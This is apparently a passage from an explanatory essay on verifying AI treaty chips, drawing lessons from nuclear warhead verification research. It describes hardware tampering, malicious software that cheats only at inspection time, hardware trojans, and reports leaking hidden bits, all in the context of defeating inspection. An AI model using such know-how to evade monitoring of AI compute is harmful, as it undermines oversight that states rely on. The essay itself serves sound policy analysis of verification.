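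Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still substitute a malicious component, even in an instrument built from simple parts, and they leave authenticating the detector, cables, power supply and neutron source to later work. They tested simple plates of uranium rather than anything shaped like a warhead, and have not yet tried to detect a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unstable, with count rates varying by more than 15% in a single day, so the main result uses only the two days without this problem.

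### Whether anyone can prove that electronics have no vulnerabilities

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya supports the case against mutually trusted chips by quoting a "review" as saying that "there is at present no accepted method" for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. The draft links to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research article proposing a new way to inspect warheads, not a survey of the field. The method's main claimed advantage is that it protects information without electronics or software, so the researchers had an interest in stressing the weaknesses of electronics.

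The quotation is also ten years old, but later work gives little reason to think the situation has changed. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system. Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that authentication remained an open problem, despite several field exercises. In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues argued that inspectors cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of tiny transistors.

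For that last claim they cite Yan and Glaser's 2015 review, which predates the imaging tests at Bochum. Given those tests, the claim is too sweeping when inspectors are allowed to destroy the chip and have an untampered layout to compare it with. The claim is much stronger for a chip that inspectors are about to use, because they can't destroy it.

The 2016 quotation also sets a very high standard. A vulnerability might be an accidental design flaw, a software mistake or a signal that leaks through the power supply. Nobody can prove that an ordinary bank's computers are free of all of these either. States may need only enough evidence to make cheating too risky, which is the standard Cankaya applies to the rest of the verification system. By that standard, the lack of a proof does not disqualify a treaty chip, but states would need another way to estimate the risk.

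Vavrek and colleagues tested a way to check whether a host has tampered with an instrument. The inspector runs the instrument with a secret series of random settings and records the results before handing it to the host, then repeats the series when it comes back. If nobody has tampered with the instrument, the two sets of results should agree, apart from the normal randomness of radiation.

In the first trial, malicious software added 10% to the gamma-ray count, but only between 2 and 3 p.m., the agreed time of the inspection. This could have let a host remove a tenth of a warhead's material without changing the apparent total much. The inspector's series included random changes to the instrument's clock, which triggered the malicious software. Of 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold, and none did on an untampered instrument.

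In a second trial the malicious software adjusted any count that looked wrong, and 70 of the 100 comparisons raised an alarm. This time the researchers had to double the alarm threshold, probably because the detector had drifted between runs. The untampered instrument still produced one apparent false alarm.

A more careful cheater could make the software wait until it detected weapons material, so a test with caesium would never trigger the cheating. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Vavrek and colleagues mention as a comparison, cheated in the opposite way, by recognising an emissions test and lowering their emissions during it. Random testing is also of limited use on a finished information barrier, which usually outputs between one and six bits. Restricting the output protects the host but leaves the inspector less to compare.

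### What carries over to treaty chips

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. Baker looked at agreements that stop new states from getting nuclear weapons, agreements that limit American and Russian arsenals, and agreements that ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. Baker argues that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules through chips would be no harder than those nuclear negotiators have already managed.

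One of those preparations is to develop secure, affordable methods of verifying hardware that also protect private data. Builders of warhead instruments have been struggling with much the same task. The systems in Baker's comparison mainly tracked nuclear material, counted missiles and bombers, or listened for explosions. Their success is good evidence that rivals will admit inspectors and share sensitive locations, but not much evidence about whether they could agree on the contents of a chip. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a retelling of Cankaya's proposal, points out that the United States and Russia made verified nuclear deals for decades without trusting each other, but the same caution applies.

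Pessimists can also read too much into the nuclear record. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. No treaty with a deadline and leaders who wanted it to succeed ever depended on the prototypes. CargoScan might also have looked like a failure if nobody had needed it at Votkinsk. Kütt and Glaser see the reverse effect, in which distrust of the electronics keeps warhead measurements out of treaties. Both explanations could be true, and the record does not show which mattered more.

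The most useful lesson from the nuclear researchers is that a treaty chip should do as little as possible. Their instruments have gone from five computers to one old processor, the 6502, and then to a circuit with no processor. But a treaty chip can be simplified only so far. A 6502 runs at about a million cycles per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, so about 12,500 bytes would arrive in each cycle. Kowitt and colleagues' circuit cannot be reprogrammed, which makes it easier to trust but awkward for an AI treaty whose rules may change every year.

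States could apply the argument from age more directly by using processors made before anyone was discussing AI treaties. These are plentiful, and the 6502's current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. Old processors would suit simple tasks such as checking an identity or comparing two results. But an intelligence agency might have put a general-purpose backdoor in a commercial chip without any treaty in mind. This seems very unlikely for a processor as small as the 6502, but more likely for the faster ones that a state would be tempted to use instead.

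Random selection should work better for chips than for warhead instruments, because treaty chips would be far more numerous. The American team that made New START's inspection equipment produced fewer than 24 sets, according to Sandia Lab News. Destroying eight instruments out of ten leaves only two to use, while opening 60 chips out of 10,000 uses up less than 1% of the run. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about 1 in 1,000 finished devices and imaging at least some of those in detail. They would also assign devices to customers as randomly as possible, so that a cheat could not arrange to receive a tampered batch.

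A treaty chip could be exposed to tampering for far longer than a warhead instrument. The instrument measures for minutes while guards from both sides watch it, but a chip might sit in the inspected state's data centre for five years. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with physical access can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection.

Inspectors could repeat secret random tests on installed chips. Detailed logs from a chip would give them more to compare than a green light does, though a trojan triggered only by a particular signal could still stay hidden. The logs could also leak secrets, because a chip that sends reports for years could hide a few bits in each one. A good information barrier avoids this problem by giving only a yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a stolen secret.

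Aarne and Petrie propose a fallback for states that cannot agree on a single processor. Two rival blocs would each design and make their own version, every result would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. The proposal borrows from designs in which each side trusts only its own devices, but puts the two devices in one box. The blocs would still need a mechanism they both trust to compare the results, and an enclosure around it that neither could open unnoticed. A circuit that only compares two strings of bits can be very small, so it may be the part of a treaty chip best suited to the nuclear researchers' methods.
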